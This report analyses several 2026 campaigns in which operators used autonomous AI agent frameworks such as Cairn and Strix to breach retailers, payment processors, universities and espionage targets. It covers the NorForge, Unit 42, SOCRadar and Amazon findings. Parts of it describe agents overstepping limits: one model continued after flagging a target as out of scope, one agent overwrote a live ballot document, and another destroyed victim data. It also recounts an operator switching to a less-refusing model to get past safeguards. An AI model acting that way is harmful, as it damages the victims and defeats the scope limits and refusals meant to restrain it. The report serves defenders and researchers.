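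VULONE points to a China-linked, Chinese-speaking operator who wanted money. Some of the scripts had comments in Simplified Chinese. VULONE found no evidence of state sponsorship in the files it examined. The operator attacked retailers and payment companies as well as defence and intelligence targets, which fits a financial motive better than espionage. Such an operator could still sell access to a government without leaving any sign of it in the files.

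VULONE thinks the billing and identity records behind the operator's AI accounts offer the best chance of finding the operator's name. The companies that sold the access hold those records, so a security researcher would need their cooperation. The operator used six subscriptions and 16 accounts at a coding service called CodeBuddy, partly to keep costs down, and may have left a real payment card or telephone number on any of the accounts.

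### The earlier "SOUL" campaign

VULONE says that its case is not attributable to the previously reported "SOUL" campaign, although the two share an exploitation engine. This almost certainly refers to the attacks on online retailers, although that is an inference from the following matches. On the server that Gambit recovered, Hermes ran with a Chinese-language persona (a description of the role a model should play) titled "SOUL - Red Team Operator". The operator in Gambit's case also used Cairn, and Gambit published its findings almost four weeks before VULONE appeared.

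Both operators used Chinese, seem to have wanted money, and attacked retailers, a description that also broadly fits the busiest group in NorForge's survey. The timing could also fit a single operator who lost one server and started again on another. Gambit published on 22 September and took steps to shut down the infrastructure it had found, and the first of the 66 later projects began two days after that.

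Some evidence points against this. The retail operator bought model access through OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, while the later one relied on subscriptions and a collection of coding accounts. But an operator can change suppliers. VULONE's conclusion means only that it could not link the campaigns, which doesn't prove that different people ran them. The shared engine is very little evidence either way, because anyone can download Cairn.

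### Payment processors

SOCRadar's Threat Research Unit published *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* on 30 November. The researchers found an operator's server open on the internet, with agent logs, scripts and stolen data on it (ThreatRoundup, *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target*, 2026). They relied entirely on files from that server and did not contact any victim's or attacker's system, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (2026). SOCRadar was more cautious than VULONE, but had fewer ways to check what it found.

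The operator began by screening 188 websites of merchants in riskier kinds of online trade, such as pharmacies, food supplements and betting, to find out which payment companies received their customers' full card numbers and security codes. One such company, which the customers have probably never heard of, may serve many shops, so an intruder who gets into its database can steal card details from all of them.

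Between 17 and 25 November, the operator ran Strix 28 times against 26 payment and affiliate providers (affiliate networks pay websites for sending customers to a seller). Strix logged 105 weaknesses, of which it rated three critical and 13 high. The operator needed only a few exploitable weaknesses. The methods, which ThreatRoundup calls "nothing exotic", included using weak passwords and access keys that companies had accidentally made public.

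SOCRadar believes with medium confidence that Cairn's agents then extracted the cards. Faisal reports that researchers found 362 Cairn-related files covering 160 task numbers. The extraction followed numbered intents, as expected with Cairn, and passed through a second server that a public database of malicious infrastructure had already linked to Cairn.

This is good evidence that the operator used Cairn, and fairly good evidence that Cairn handled the thefts. Medium confidence still seems right, because SOCRadar did not connect to the second server, where the operator extracted and collected the data. If the project's blackboard was there, the researchers could not read the full sequence of facts and intents. The remaining files may also not show whether an agent or the operator ran a particular script.

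SOCRadar based its count of the stolen cards on the data on the exposed server. The third processor's minimum in the table follows from the other figures.

| Processor | Records taken | Unique card numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish payment platform | About 3.46 million payment records | 545,165 |
| UK payment gateway | 527,478 sales records | 191,123 |
| Payment aggregator serving the Russian market | No separate figure | At least 1,505 |
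| All three | | 737,793 |

Almost all the cards came from two companies. The Spanish platform had encrypted its stored card numbers, but the attackers recovered the key and decrypted every one. They had eight working administrator accounts at the UK gateway. In total, they took 4,053,935 records from five organisations, including cards and other kinds of data.

The total excludes duplicates and test numbers. Every number in it has a valid structure, but that does not mean every card still works, and only 400,250 had not expired. Security codes accompanied 184,965 of the cards, so at most that many were both unexpired and stored with a code, the combination most useful to a thief. ThreatRoundup advises payment firms never to keep security codes once a payment has been authorised. The stolen codes suggest that at least one of the firms kept them, although the attackers may have captured some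 as customers paid.

The cards came from many countries, led by Spain with 119,904, the UK with 94,416 and Australia with 92,774. iTnews' *AI agents helped steal 93,000 Australian card numbers* uses the Australian figure, and *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) gives the overall total. Both articles rely on SOCRadar's counts, so they do not independently confirm them. Card issuers could confirm the counts by matching the card numbers to their customers' accounts, and SOCRadar has offered them the details so that they can replace the cards.

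SOCRadar reports "confirmed exposure" at five other organisations: an affiliate network in Vietnam, a pharmacy network's payment portal, an online pharmacy in the UK, a cryptocurrency payment processor in Poland and a payment gateway in Portugal. The researchers presumably confirmed this from the server's files, as they did not test the victims' systems. The attackers also gained access to the operating system at a fourth payment processor, but SOCRadar found no card data from that company.

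The operator's haul was large, but some of the work failed. The operator generated about 129.6 million username and password combinations for payment and betting sites, and the surviving logs contain no successful login with any of them. The volume of automated activity can therefore be a very bad measure of its results.

The models did little to hinder the operator. Strix's standard instructions state that the agent has full authorisation, and the operator also described the job as an authorised assessment. The model once flagged that a target might be outside the permitted scope, but then justified continuing and did so. For the last four runs, the operator switched from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to a version that supposedly refuses less often. SOCRadar thinks this may have been an attempt to get around safeguards, although the earlier model had blocked little.

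SOCRadar has medium confidence in its view of the operator's role and financial motive, and low confidence about the operator's identity. It had not seen the cards on sale, but the files were in a layout that criminal card shops use, which suggests the operator intended to sell the cards. It has notified the affected organisations and has not linked the thefts to any known group.

As in the retail campaign, Strix searched for weaknesses before Cairn took over. In both cases, the operator bought access to DeepSeek models through OpenRouter and stole payment cards. The same operator could be behind both, but the resemblance is weak evidence because Strix and Cairn are free and complement each other. Anyone who wanted to automate card theft could have chosen the same combination, or copied it from the account Gambit had published two months earlier.

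## A survey of Cairn control panels left open on the internet

Gambit, VULONE and SOCRadar each studied one operator's server, while the security company NorForge studied many operators by reading Cairn control panels that anyone could open without a password. Gambit's September report on the retail attacks prompted the search, and NorForge published its findings on 19 October 2026. The author signs the post as Snorre. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) gives the full name as Snorre Fagerland and dates the first finds to around 2 October.

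### What an open panel reveals

If a panel has no login, a stranger can read everything on it that its operator can. This can include the target's identity, the operator's goal, the weaknesses the agents have found, the passwords and access keys they hold, and whether they have broken in.

Cairn panels are easy to leave open by mistake because the program comes without a login. slabb confirmed this in *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login* (2026) by reading the source code and running a copy. Operators have to add protection themselves, and some do, since NorForge also found locked panels.

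In one project that Snorre describes, the agents attacked a major US online retailer. Some branches failed, but another reached the goal by planting a web shell, a hidden page that lets an intruder send commands to a server. The retailer's staff might find the web shell but would struggle to reconstruct the failed attempts.

Some panels also put their operators at risk. One task contained credentials that gave full control of the server where the attackers kept their data. NorForge learned less about costs from the panels because it could not see how many tokens the agents had used.

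### Separating malicious panels from legitimate ones

Some of the panels were empty, and others appeared to be demonstrations or to belong to genuine penetration testers. NorForge excluded these and judged more than 20 of the remaining panels likely malicious.

The choice of targets is probably the best evidence for that judgement. The largest group is easy to judge, because nobody could plausibly have had permission from more than a thousand unrelated shops in several countries. A panel with only one or two targets is harder, because a red team may give its agents the same goal as an intruder. A statement in the instructions that the work is authorised is weak evidence, since intruders tell their models this too. NorForge may have misjudged a few of the smaller panels, in either direction.

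The number of panels also differs from the number of attackers. NorForge first found only a handful of panels, but new ones soon came online, and their targets, language and instructions showed that many belonged to the same operators. Snorre sorted much of the activity into a few clusters, sets of panels with enough in common to suggest a shared operator. Each cluster has a label beginning with AIA, for "AI Activity". A cluster could belong to one person or to several people who share tools and target lists.

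### The largest group, AIA0001

AIA0001 used Chinese and was by far the most active group. NorForge linked it to 14 panels and more than 1,100 projects, or about 80 per panel. The total is over ten times the 105 projects Gambit found on the retail operator's server, although such counts depend on how each operator divides up the work. NorForge has high confidence that the group is malicious but describes its link to the 14 panels as only likely.

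Most of the targets were in the United States, Japan and Australia. The group seems to have wanted lasting access to online shops and payment systems so it could make money from them later. An intruder with such access could add a card skimmer at any time or sell the access to someone else.

The operator appears to have automated much of the target selection. According to a typical task, an automated browser has confirmed that customers can place orders at the shops it covers. These shops are in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia and have traffic of between 200,000 and 1.5 million, presumably visits per month. The operator may have chosen this range to exclude tiny shops, which have few cards to steal, and the largest ones, which tend to have the strongest security teams.

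The human's instructions to the agents outlined the preferred methods of attack in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters article. The agents then worked for hours on their own. In one case, they found no weakness in a large company's main public application, so they searched records for related systems and found a control panel belonging to the company. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had made its server run their commands. Some of these techniques impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades.

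It is unclear which models the group used. Reuters describes an apparent mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, but Claude Code can run with another company's model. *Dentro Cairn* (Fadda, 2026) reports that one worker's name on the panels combined Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the name is accurate, this worker used Anthropic's software but not an Anthropic model. But an operator can give a worker any name, so billing records would be much better evidence.

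### The other groups and their motives

At least seven of the likely malicious panels fall outside AIA0001. Reuters describes two other hackers whom Fagerland observed. One stole a large collection of credit card data, and the other tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. These two probably operate the remaining clusters, since Fadda counts three clusters, each with a different strategy. Arghire names persistent access and financial theft as the attackers' aims.

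Anyone can ask Cairn's agents to empty an exchange, as the operator did in the attempted robbery. A goal on a panel shows what the operator wants, but it doesn't show whether the agents came close to achieving it.

All of the likely malicious activity Snorre saw appeared to have a financial motive, and none of it was obviously state-sponsored. But Snorre assumed that state-sponsored intruders would know how to secure their panels, in which case the survey would have missed them. So although the survey is good evidence that criminals use Cairn, the lack of obvious state-sponsored activity is very weak evidence that spies don't. Unit 42 reported probable intelligence collection in November, and the open server in Amazon's China-nexus case suggests that criminals may not be the only operators who leave their servers open.

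### The victims and their replies

Reuters received NorForge's report before publication and examined the Chinese-speaking hacker's Cairn activity for itself. NorForge had not named the victims, but the reporters identified them. The campaign began on 25 September and had reached more than 1,200 sites by about 16 October, with break-ins at more than 100 companies. Reuters could not determine to what extent the breaches had led to data theft.

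A hundred companies out of 1,200 sites is about 8%, fairly close to NorForge's estimated success rate of about 10%, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). NorForge also estimated an average cost of about $5 per project, including those that failed or stopped early. At a 10% success rate, this works out to about $50 per break-in. The cost estimate could be well off because NorForge had to guess the token use, and it leaves out the operator's time and servers.

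The agents attempted about 57 sites a day, and the successful break-ins took an average of just under 23 hours. If the failures took as long and each site had its own project, about 55 projects would have been running at any moment, or about four on each panel. A small group of people could hardly have supervised that many closely.

The companies' replies are especially useful because, unlike the panels, they don't depend on what the agents wrote.

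| Company | Reply | What the reply supports |
|---|---|---|
| Deere, a maker of farm equipment | It had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information | An incident took place |
| SharkNinja, a maker of home appliances | The hack hit a separate site with only product-support information, and the threat was over | A break-in at a minor site |
| Cummins, an engine maker | It was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside vendor runs | A possible incident |
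| Two smaller businesses | Both acknowledged a compromise | Two break-ins |
| Other victims listed on the panels | None | Nothing either way |

Only four of the more than 100 companies acknowledged an incident, but the others' silence is weak evidence that the agents made up their results. A company that has just learned of a possible break-in has good reasons to investigate before talking to a reporter, and some of the messages may never have reached the right person.

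SharkNinja's reply suggests that some of the break-ins were less serious than the companies' names imply, as does Cummins's reply if that attack is confirmed. The operator wanted access to shops and payment systems, but a product-support site may hold nothing worth selling. Large companies often have dozens of minor websites, some run by contractors, and these can be easier to break into than the main shop. But companies have an interest in playing down incidents, and an early statement that there is no sign of data theft can change as an investigation continues.

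### What a successful project proves

An agent decides when a Cairn project has succeeded, and how much a success proves depends on the goal. One operator might ask for a web shell on any of a company's servers, while another might ask for its customer database. NorForge stressed that the groups used different criteria for success, according to Radar Digital, so an overall success rate combines results that are not really comparable.

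VULONE recorded some level of access in almost three-quarters of the projects it examined, compared with about 10% in NorForge's survey. VULONE counted several levels of access and looked only at active projects, so the gap may reflect these differences in method more than the skill of the agents.

The agents' own reports may also be wrong, but NorForge checked some cases directly and found the intruders' access tools on the attacked sites. Those checks and the companies' replies make it very likely that many of the more than 100 reported break-ins were real. They do not confirm every case, and a few may be mistakes.

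Even when a break-in is real, the panel may show that the agents reached a server but not whether anyone copied data from it. If the goal was only lasting access, the theft could happen weeks later through a different program and never appear on the panel. The access may also have ended soon after the project did, for instance if the company updated its software and removed the web shell.

A failed project can still put its target at risk. The agents may have found a weakness or a working password before they ran out of time, and anyone who reads the panel can continue from where they stopped. NorForge found hundreds of secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and an automated tool classed 11% of them, at least a few dozen, as valid. The true share may be higher, because such a tool can usually test only the kinds of secret it recognises.

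### Harm to the clients of legitimate testers

Many of the open panels appeared to belong to legitimate red teams, which had accidentally published their clients' weaknesses where criminals could read them.

Penetration testers normally keep their results confidential, because a good report explains how to break in. An open Cairn panel may be even more useful to an intruder than a finished report, because it updates during the test, often before the client has had a chance to fix anything, and can include working passwords as well as descriptions of the flaws. Some clients also give their testers accounts or internal documents that outsiders don't have.

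These clients are in one respect worse off than the criminals' victims, who already had an intruder in their systems or trying to get in. A legitimate test may have been the first time anyone looked for a way into the client's network, and the open panel makes the results available to everyone. The client may not know that someone has read them, since reading the tester's panel leaves no trace on the client's own systems.

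The testers are mostly responsible, because they chose to put a real client's data on an unprotected page. Snorre calls this highly problematic but does not name the red teams. This was probably right, because naming a tester while its panel was still open would have helped intruders find its clients' weaknesses. But a company that recently paid for a test can't tell from NorForge's post whether it was affected, and would have to ask its tester.

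### Redaction and notification

NorForge wanted to publish evidence of the attacks from the malicious panels, but that evidence included the victims' names, unfixed vulnerabilities and passwords. It removed these details from its screenshots and said it would withhold the panels' addresses until the panels were offline.

On the day of publication, NorForge was still working with Reuters to notify the affected organisations and trying to get the malicious panels taken down. Radar Digital reports that some panels had remained accessible during the investigation and that their removal depended on the hosting companies. AIA0001 seemed to prefer a single hosting company, so one company's response could have determined whether most of its panels stayed online.

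Publishing while some panels were still open was risky, because the post revealed that unprotected Cairn panels with valid credentials existed, and VULONE's case shows that strangers do copy such material when they find it. But waiting would have left shop owners unable to protect themselves against an attack they hadn't heard of, while AIA0001's agents were still breaking into shops. There were more than 100 companies to reach, and some did not answer messages, so publicity may have been the quickest way to get their attention.

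Notifying victims matters more than removing the panels. Taking a panel offline stops strangers from reading it and may interrupt its projects, but it leaves any web shell on a victim's site in place. The operator can start a new panel elsewhere and use the same access until the victim finds and closes it.

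## Unit 42's case: 25 operations against at least 19 organisations

NorForge found no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open control panels, but Snorre expected spies to restrict access to theirs. On 12 November 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 published a study of attackers whose panel had a login page and whose targets suggest espionage more than theft. The attackers ran 25 operations with Cairn in August and September against at least 19 organisations, and gained unauthorised access to, or took data from, 10 of them.

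### What the researchers could see

Much of the evidence comes from Cairn's own logs. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) cites them as the basis for the figures on the largest known loss of records. News accounts of the study do not explain how Unit 42 obtained the logs. The login page makes it less likely that the researchers opened an unprotected panel, as NorForge did. But a server with a locked panel can still leak in other ways, and VULONE got its first files from an open directory on the operator's server.

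If the logs came from a full copy of the attackers' server, they probably cover everything the attackers did there, but a partial set could leave out whole operations.

EconoTimes points out that the totals don't show how many operations succeeded, because Unit 42 could not link every operation to a specific target. Ten of the 19 known targets suffered some kind of breach. Several operations may have gone after the same organisation, so dividing 10 by 25 to get 40% doesn't give the success rate. Unit 42 also didn't name the organisations, which makes it hard for outsiders to ask them what happened, as Reuters asked the companies on NorForge's panels.

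### The targets and the link to China

Seven of the targets are in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three are in defence or defence policy, and four are in human rights and civil society. At least five others are outside these groups.

Unit 42 assessed with moderate confidence that the activity was China-nexus intelligence collection, but said its evidence did not confirm that the Chinese government was involved. It labelled the activity CL-STA-1238, where "CL" stands for a cluster of activity and "STA" for a state-backed motive, so readers could take the label for a firmer verdict than Unit 42 gave.

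Unit 42 gave three grounds for the link to China: the attackers wrote instructions in Chinese, used Chinese AI models and chose targets consistent with such a link. The language is decent evidence of who typed the instructions, but the criminals in Gambit's, VULONE's and NorForge's cases used Chinese too. The models are weaker evidence because anyone can download them, and an attacker in any country might prefer them because they are cheaper or refuse less often. The attackers' server was in Hong Kong, but this adds little because people can rent servers almost anywhere.

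The argument therefore rests mostly on the choice of targets. A government might well be interested in chip suppliers, defence-policy bodies and human rights groups, which have little in common that a card thief would want. Some victims fit this pattern less well, such as a US teachers' union, which holds many people's personal details that a spy might collect but a criminal could also sell. Moderate confidence seems about right for a case based on a pattern among fewer than 20 organisations.

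Unit 42 also believes that one operator or a small team ran the whole campaign. The attackers made simultaneous attempts against 19 organisations within two weeks, but this is much weaker evidence of a large group when attackers use Cairn, because its agents do most of the work that would otherwise need more people. The attackers also used one customised version of the program, which fits a small team, although colleagues in a larger organisation could share it.

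### A customised Cairn

The attackers ran a customised copy of Cairn with an added package of exploitation skills, according to Mirko Zorz. A skill is usually a set of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an AI agent can consult when a task calls for it.

This differs from the version that competed in the Tencent contest, which its developer says used no tools specific to the field. The skills may have made up for a weaker model or saved the agents from working out the same method again for each target. The attacks combined Cairn, a model and human expertise prepared in advance, and it is hard to tell from the logs how much each contributed.

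The basic process stayed the same. An operation ended when the model decided it had met the goal, when it ran out of options or when the operator stopped it. Some operations lasted about 20 minutes and others more than 50 hours. Length alone doesn't show how well an operation went, since an agent can finish quickly because it found an easy way in or ran out of options.

### The models

Thirteen operations used GLM 5.2, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The attackers seem to have compared the models, and switched to Pro for new attempts on targets that had withstood Flash. This makes the success rates of the two DeepSeek models hard to compare, even with complete records, because Pro could be the better model and still succeed less often if the attackers mostly used it on targets where Flash had failed.

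Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, released GLM 5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it soon afterwards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that the operator in Gambit's retail case used to steer the campaign. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so about four months later an attacker could download a model with similar hacking ability.

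All 13 GLM operations in Unit 42's study used a model that was the newest GLM only until 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai said it would hold back the new model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The campaign is therefore a poor guide to what the same attackers could do with Cairn a few months later.

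Neither the GLM model nor the DeepSeek models refused the work. CAISI had already described GLM 5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed".

In an earlier campaign studied by Unit 42, a Chinese-speaking attacker ran DeepSeek in Hermes, the agent program also used in the retail case. The attacker had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex but used neither for attacks, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it eventually disabled a linked account. Unit 42 concluded that the Western companies' controls had probably limited the attacker and encouraged the choice of DeepSeek.

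Such controls depend partly on a company being able to monitor and close accounts, which it can't do when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Refusals by US models may therefore push attackers towards other models more than they prevent attacks, though this still has some value while those models are weaker.

### What happened to the victims

The accounts of the study describe four breaches in some detail.

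| Organisation | What the attackers reached or changed |
|---|---|
| Industry standards body | Dozens of working logins, control over meeting and voting functions through customers' accounts, and an overwritten ballot document |
| US teachers' union | More than 1 million member records, about 31,000 contact records and staff password hashes |
| Semiconductor company | New administrator accounts and a lasting access token on a production system |
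| Organisation linked to a defence-policy programme | About 500 user records, some with US military or government email addresses |

In the strangest case, the attackers overwrote a document from a live ballot at a standards body, whose members vote on technical rules that whole industries follow. Someone who could also control the voting functions might try to influence a standard. But overwriting a document is odd for a spy, because it collects no information and may alert the victim. An agent may have been testing whether it could change files and chosen a real one, which would resemble the retail campaign, where an agent's cleanup routine destroyed a victim's data. The damage would then have been accidental, but the standards body would still have to check whether anyone had voted on the wrong text.

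The union's figures come from Cairn's logs of what the agents accessed. Unit 42 did not establish that the attackers copied every record they could reach, so the evidence does not support a claim of "more than a million stolen records". The staff password hashes are scrambled versions of passwords. An attacker can sometimes recover the originals, especially if they are short or common, and could then get into other accounts where staff used the same password.

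At the semiconductor company, how long the access could last matters more than the number of records. The new accounts and the token, a digital key that lets a program use a system without a fresh login, could keep working after the company changed the password the attackers first used. The company would have to find and remove each of them. An intruder with administrator rights on production systems, which a business runs on every day, could disrupt its work as well as read its data.

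The 500 records from the defence-policy programme may be more useful for intelligence collection than the union's million records, because they show which officials and military staff take an interest in the programme. A spy could use such a list to choose people to approach or deceive later.

### How much the agents did alone

The operator often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, and the agents chose the steps. In the earlier DeepSeek campaign, the agent searched for targets and weaknesses and started attacks without a human, but the attacker achieved the confirmed impact by hand. In the Cairn case, the agents also carried out the exploitation. Together, the cases show that some attackers now delegate more of the job to agents. They don't show how fast agents improved, because they involve different programs and perhaps different people.

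Humans still chose the target organisations and the goals, and could step in while an operation was running. They apparently also decided when to retry a target with a stronger model. These decisions take little time but greatly affect what the agents achieve.

For one task, which targeted a supplier of semiconductor equipment, the operator gave the agents details of the company's remote-access systems, including shared passwords for several sites. An outsider who has only a company's name would normally need a lot of work or luck to get this information, so if the agents got in with those passwords, much of the credit would belong to whoever had collected them.

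That person could have got the details from an earlier break-in, bought them from another criminal or even taken them from a previous run of AI agents. But the agents didn't find them during this task, so this operation doesn't show agents going from a name to a break-in on their own. EconoTimes reports that operators "sometimes" supplied earlier research, which suggests this was not the only such case. It would be useful to know for how many of the 10 breached organisations the agents had received only a name and a goal.

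### More volume, but not more complexity

Unit 42 concluded that autonomous AI had increased the volume and coverage of exploitation but not its complexity. Attackers can try more weaknesses at more organisations, but these are the kinds of weaknesses security staff have dealt with for years, including weak and default passwords, faulty login checks, cloud services exposed to the internet and old, publicly known flaws. Unit 42's Andy Piazza also told Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*, that attackers who use tools like Cairn "can hit more targets faster".

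Britain's NCSC also found nothing novel in the weaknesses behind recent incidents. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes several campaigns in which agents automated intrusions with standard tools. Dekel and Fakterman both work on Unit 42's research, so their paper adds more cases but not an independent opinion. Still, a security company has more to gain from announcing a new kind of attack than from calling the flaws familiar, so the conclusion is somewhat more credible.

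The increase in volume is plausible but hard to measure from this campaign. Nineteen organisations in two weeks is between one and two a day, far below the 57 sites a day in the busiest group NorForge found. Ordinary scanning programs were checking thousands of sites for known flaws long before language models existed. But a scanner can't spend two days on one organisation, follow up each clue and change its approach when something fails. The gain is in how many organisations can be attacked this way at once.

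Unit 42's argument about volume depends heavily on its belief that the team was small. If five people ran the campaign, each had about four targets over the two weeks, which a skilled person might manage with ordinary tools, whereas a single person would have had much more help from the agents. To show how much Cairn added, Unit 42 would need to know how many attackers there were and what they could do without it.

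If "complexity" means the novelty of the flaws, the campaign supports the second half of Unit 42's conclusion well. But a familiar type of flaw can still take work to find. An agent can look up the public description of an old flaw in a widely used program, but a faulty login check on one organisation's own website may have no public description, so the agent has to notice that the site behaves oddly and work out why. The breach at the teachers' union began with a weakness in how the site created accounts, which was probably of this second type. Finding it was less impressive than discovering a flaw in software that millions of people use, but it required more than a list of known faults.

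Complexity can also mean the number of steps that depend on one another. At the semiconductor company, one working login led to administrator accounts and then to lasting access, which is a fairly short sequence. One sequence in Gambit's retail case had at least ten steps. Linking steps in this way is more than repeating a simple attack many times, but it isn't a new level of skill, because human intruders have long done it too.

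The flaws the agents used are also a poor measure of their ability, because an agent that finds a weak password has no reason to look for anything harder. The 10 breaches mainly show how poorly those organisations had protected themselves. The nine or more targets that apparently kept the agents out are better evidence of the agents' limits, since some presumably had no easy weakness and the agents failed to find a difficult one. This evidence is still modest, because the operator may have stopped some operations early and the models were not the best available. Eight days after Unit 42's study, Greig reported that Cairn's agents had exploited an apparent zero-day in Amazon's university case, which is a reason not to extend any conclusion about these agents' limits to Cairn in general.

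Even if the conclusion is entirely right, it is not very reassuring. Sanabria (2026) argues in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* that there have long been more easy targets than attackers with time to exploit them. The example is the 2016 breach of Uber, in which two criminals used a program to test leaked logins and found more than 100,000 that worked. They ranked the affected organisations by the popularity of their websites, attacked Uber, and used only one other set of logins before the police arrested them. Almost all of the other organisations escaped because the two criminals did not have time to attack them.

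An organisation with an old weakness on a neglected website may have gone years without a break-in because no skilled person thought it worth an afternoon's work. An agent that can follow up every working login removes much of that protection. With Cairn, an attacker needs only a domain name, a sentence and some computing time to try the weakness. This explains how Unit 42 could warn in August, according to CyberScoop, that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers, and then describe the flaws as familiar in November.

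## Amazon's case: the attacks on universities and a previously unknown flaw

On 20 November 2026, Amazon reported that Cairn's agents had broken into a university server through a flaw that nobody had publicly recorded. CJ Moses, the chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, described the case in a post titled *Chinese-nexus actor's Cairn AI agents found a zero-day on their own*. The agents seem to have found the flaw without help, but a human chose the targets and took part in a later stage of the campaign.

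### The open server

The campaign began on 8 September, and its recorded activity lasted about 48 hours. Amazon's analysts found the Cairn server behind it on 10 September, at about the time that activity ended. The server had no login, so they could read the project settings, the operator's prompts and the agents' output. The campaign may have lasted longer, because the operator may have continued on another machine.

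The targets were internet addresses linked to universities in East Asia outside mainland China. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, worked with a government partner to notify the universities but declined to tell Greig their names or country.

### Nearly a full day of failure

At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours and 148 actions on a server that ran Redis, a widely used database program. The database had no password, so they could connect to it. But the operator had told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine, and several methods of gaining that access through the database failed. The agents also tried to exploit Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021, in another program on the same server, without success.

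According to Zeljka Zorz, they used a weakness in a neighbouring program to map an internal network, then tried passwords on the systems they found there. None worked. The operation failed to get the shell access the operator wanted, but the university still had an unlocked database, and an outsider now had a map of part of its network. An operator who wanted data might have considered those 16 hours a success.

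At another university, the agents collected about 80 real usernames from public sources such as faculty directories and research papers. They tried more than 30,000 combinations of username and password over more than six hours, roughly 375 per user, but these also failed. Password-guessing programs existed long before language models, so the agents' main contribution was probably the list of usernames, which a person could have compiled in an afternoon.

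Moses stressed that the agents worked for 16 hours without breaks. This helps an attacker because an agent can keep trying a target that a person would have abandoned, but it also gives the target's staff more chances to notice the attack. Thousands of failed logins in a few hours are among the easiest signs of an attack to detect, if someone is monitoring the login records.

### The flaw in MONAI Label

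The agents succeeded against a server running MONAI Label, an open-source program that uses AI to help radiologists and researchers mark regions on CT, MRI and microscope images. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) explains that a research group can easily start such a server on its own workstation, outside the systems that the university's central IT staff keep up to date. The maintainers warn in the project's README that the program isn't meant to be exposed to the internet.

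The flaw in MONAI Label is a path traversal, which lets someone reach outside the folder where the program should keep its users' files. An attacker could write files elsewhere on the server and so run their own code there. The program comes with its login turned off, so by default anyone who could reach the server could exploit the flaw.

In a later session, the agents used the flaw again and gained root access, which normally means full control of a machine. Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026), a page that tracks the flaw, explains that an attacker's code runs with the same rights as the MONAI Label program, so the university had apparently given the program full administrator rights. With fewer rights, the flaw would have given the agents less access, although they could then have looked for a way to gain more.

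The flaw was new only in that nobody had reported it in MONAI Label before. Path traversal is an old and well-understood class of flaw, and Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, describes this example as a basic failure to check user input. MONAI Label also seems to have had little security review. The release that fixed this flaw also fixed a second path traversal flaw, and a release three days later closed two more critical holes.

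The agents found one of at least four serious flaws in a research tool. This is weak evidence that they could find one in a web browser or an operating system, which specialists examine constantly. But a scanner that checks only for known flaws would have missed this one, and a model could not have memorised a description of it, because none had been published. The agents had to work out what might be wrong with an unfamiliar program. The case therefore only partly fits Unit 42's view that AI increases the volume of attacks but not their complexity.

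### What the "11 minutes" measures

The agents found and first exploited the flaw in 11 minutes, the best-known figure from the case. That time runs from when they began to map MONAI Label's interface, the set of requests that the program accepts from other software, to when they could write files of their choice to the server. They did not yet have root access at that point.

Several headlines get this wrong. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* (2026) makes the mistake in its title, and Reed points out the same error in a Dark Reading headline. Constantin's *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (2026) is closer to correct, although the 11 minutes also include exploiting the flaw.

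| Part of the campaign | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the Redis server | About 16 hours | No shell access |
| Password guessing | More than six hours | No working login |
| MONAI Label, from mapping the interface to writing files | About 11 minutes | Ability to write files to the server |
| MONAI Label, later session | Outside the 11 minutes | Root access |

The 11 minutes are less than half of one percent of the 48 hours. They come from one program with a fairly simple flaw, the only target where the agents' attack worked, so they are a poor guide to how long Cairn usually needs. The two failures together took about 22 hours, and a defender who planned only for 11-minute attacks would be preparing for an unusual case.

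The speed still matters. Moses warned that an agent that finds and exploits a zero-day in minutes can finish before many security teams have assessed the first alert. That fairly describes the first stage. The university's staff had another chance to stop the intruder between the session that wrote files and the one that gained root access, but the flaw did not require that pause, and other agents could go straight from one step to the next.

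### What the operator supplied

The operator gave the agents a list of addresses and variations on a single goal. The agents planned the attacks, tried them and changed their approach after each failure, without the operator choosing each step. They also had to find out for themselves that one of the targets ran MONAI Label.

If the operator had given Cairn a hint about the flaw, Amazon's analysts would probably have seen the hint in the project's record. The operator could have put it somewhere else, such as in a customised tool, but that would be an odd way to pass on something that fits in one sentence.

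The human operator took a larger role after the discovery. For one session, the operator gave the agents a tunnel (a relay that carries traffic into a private network) into a second university network running the same vulnerable software. The operator then told them to attack other machines there, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

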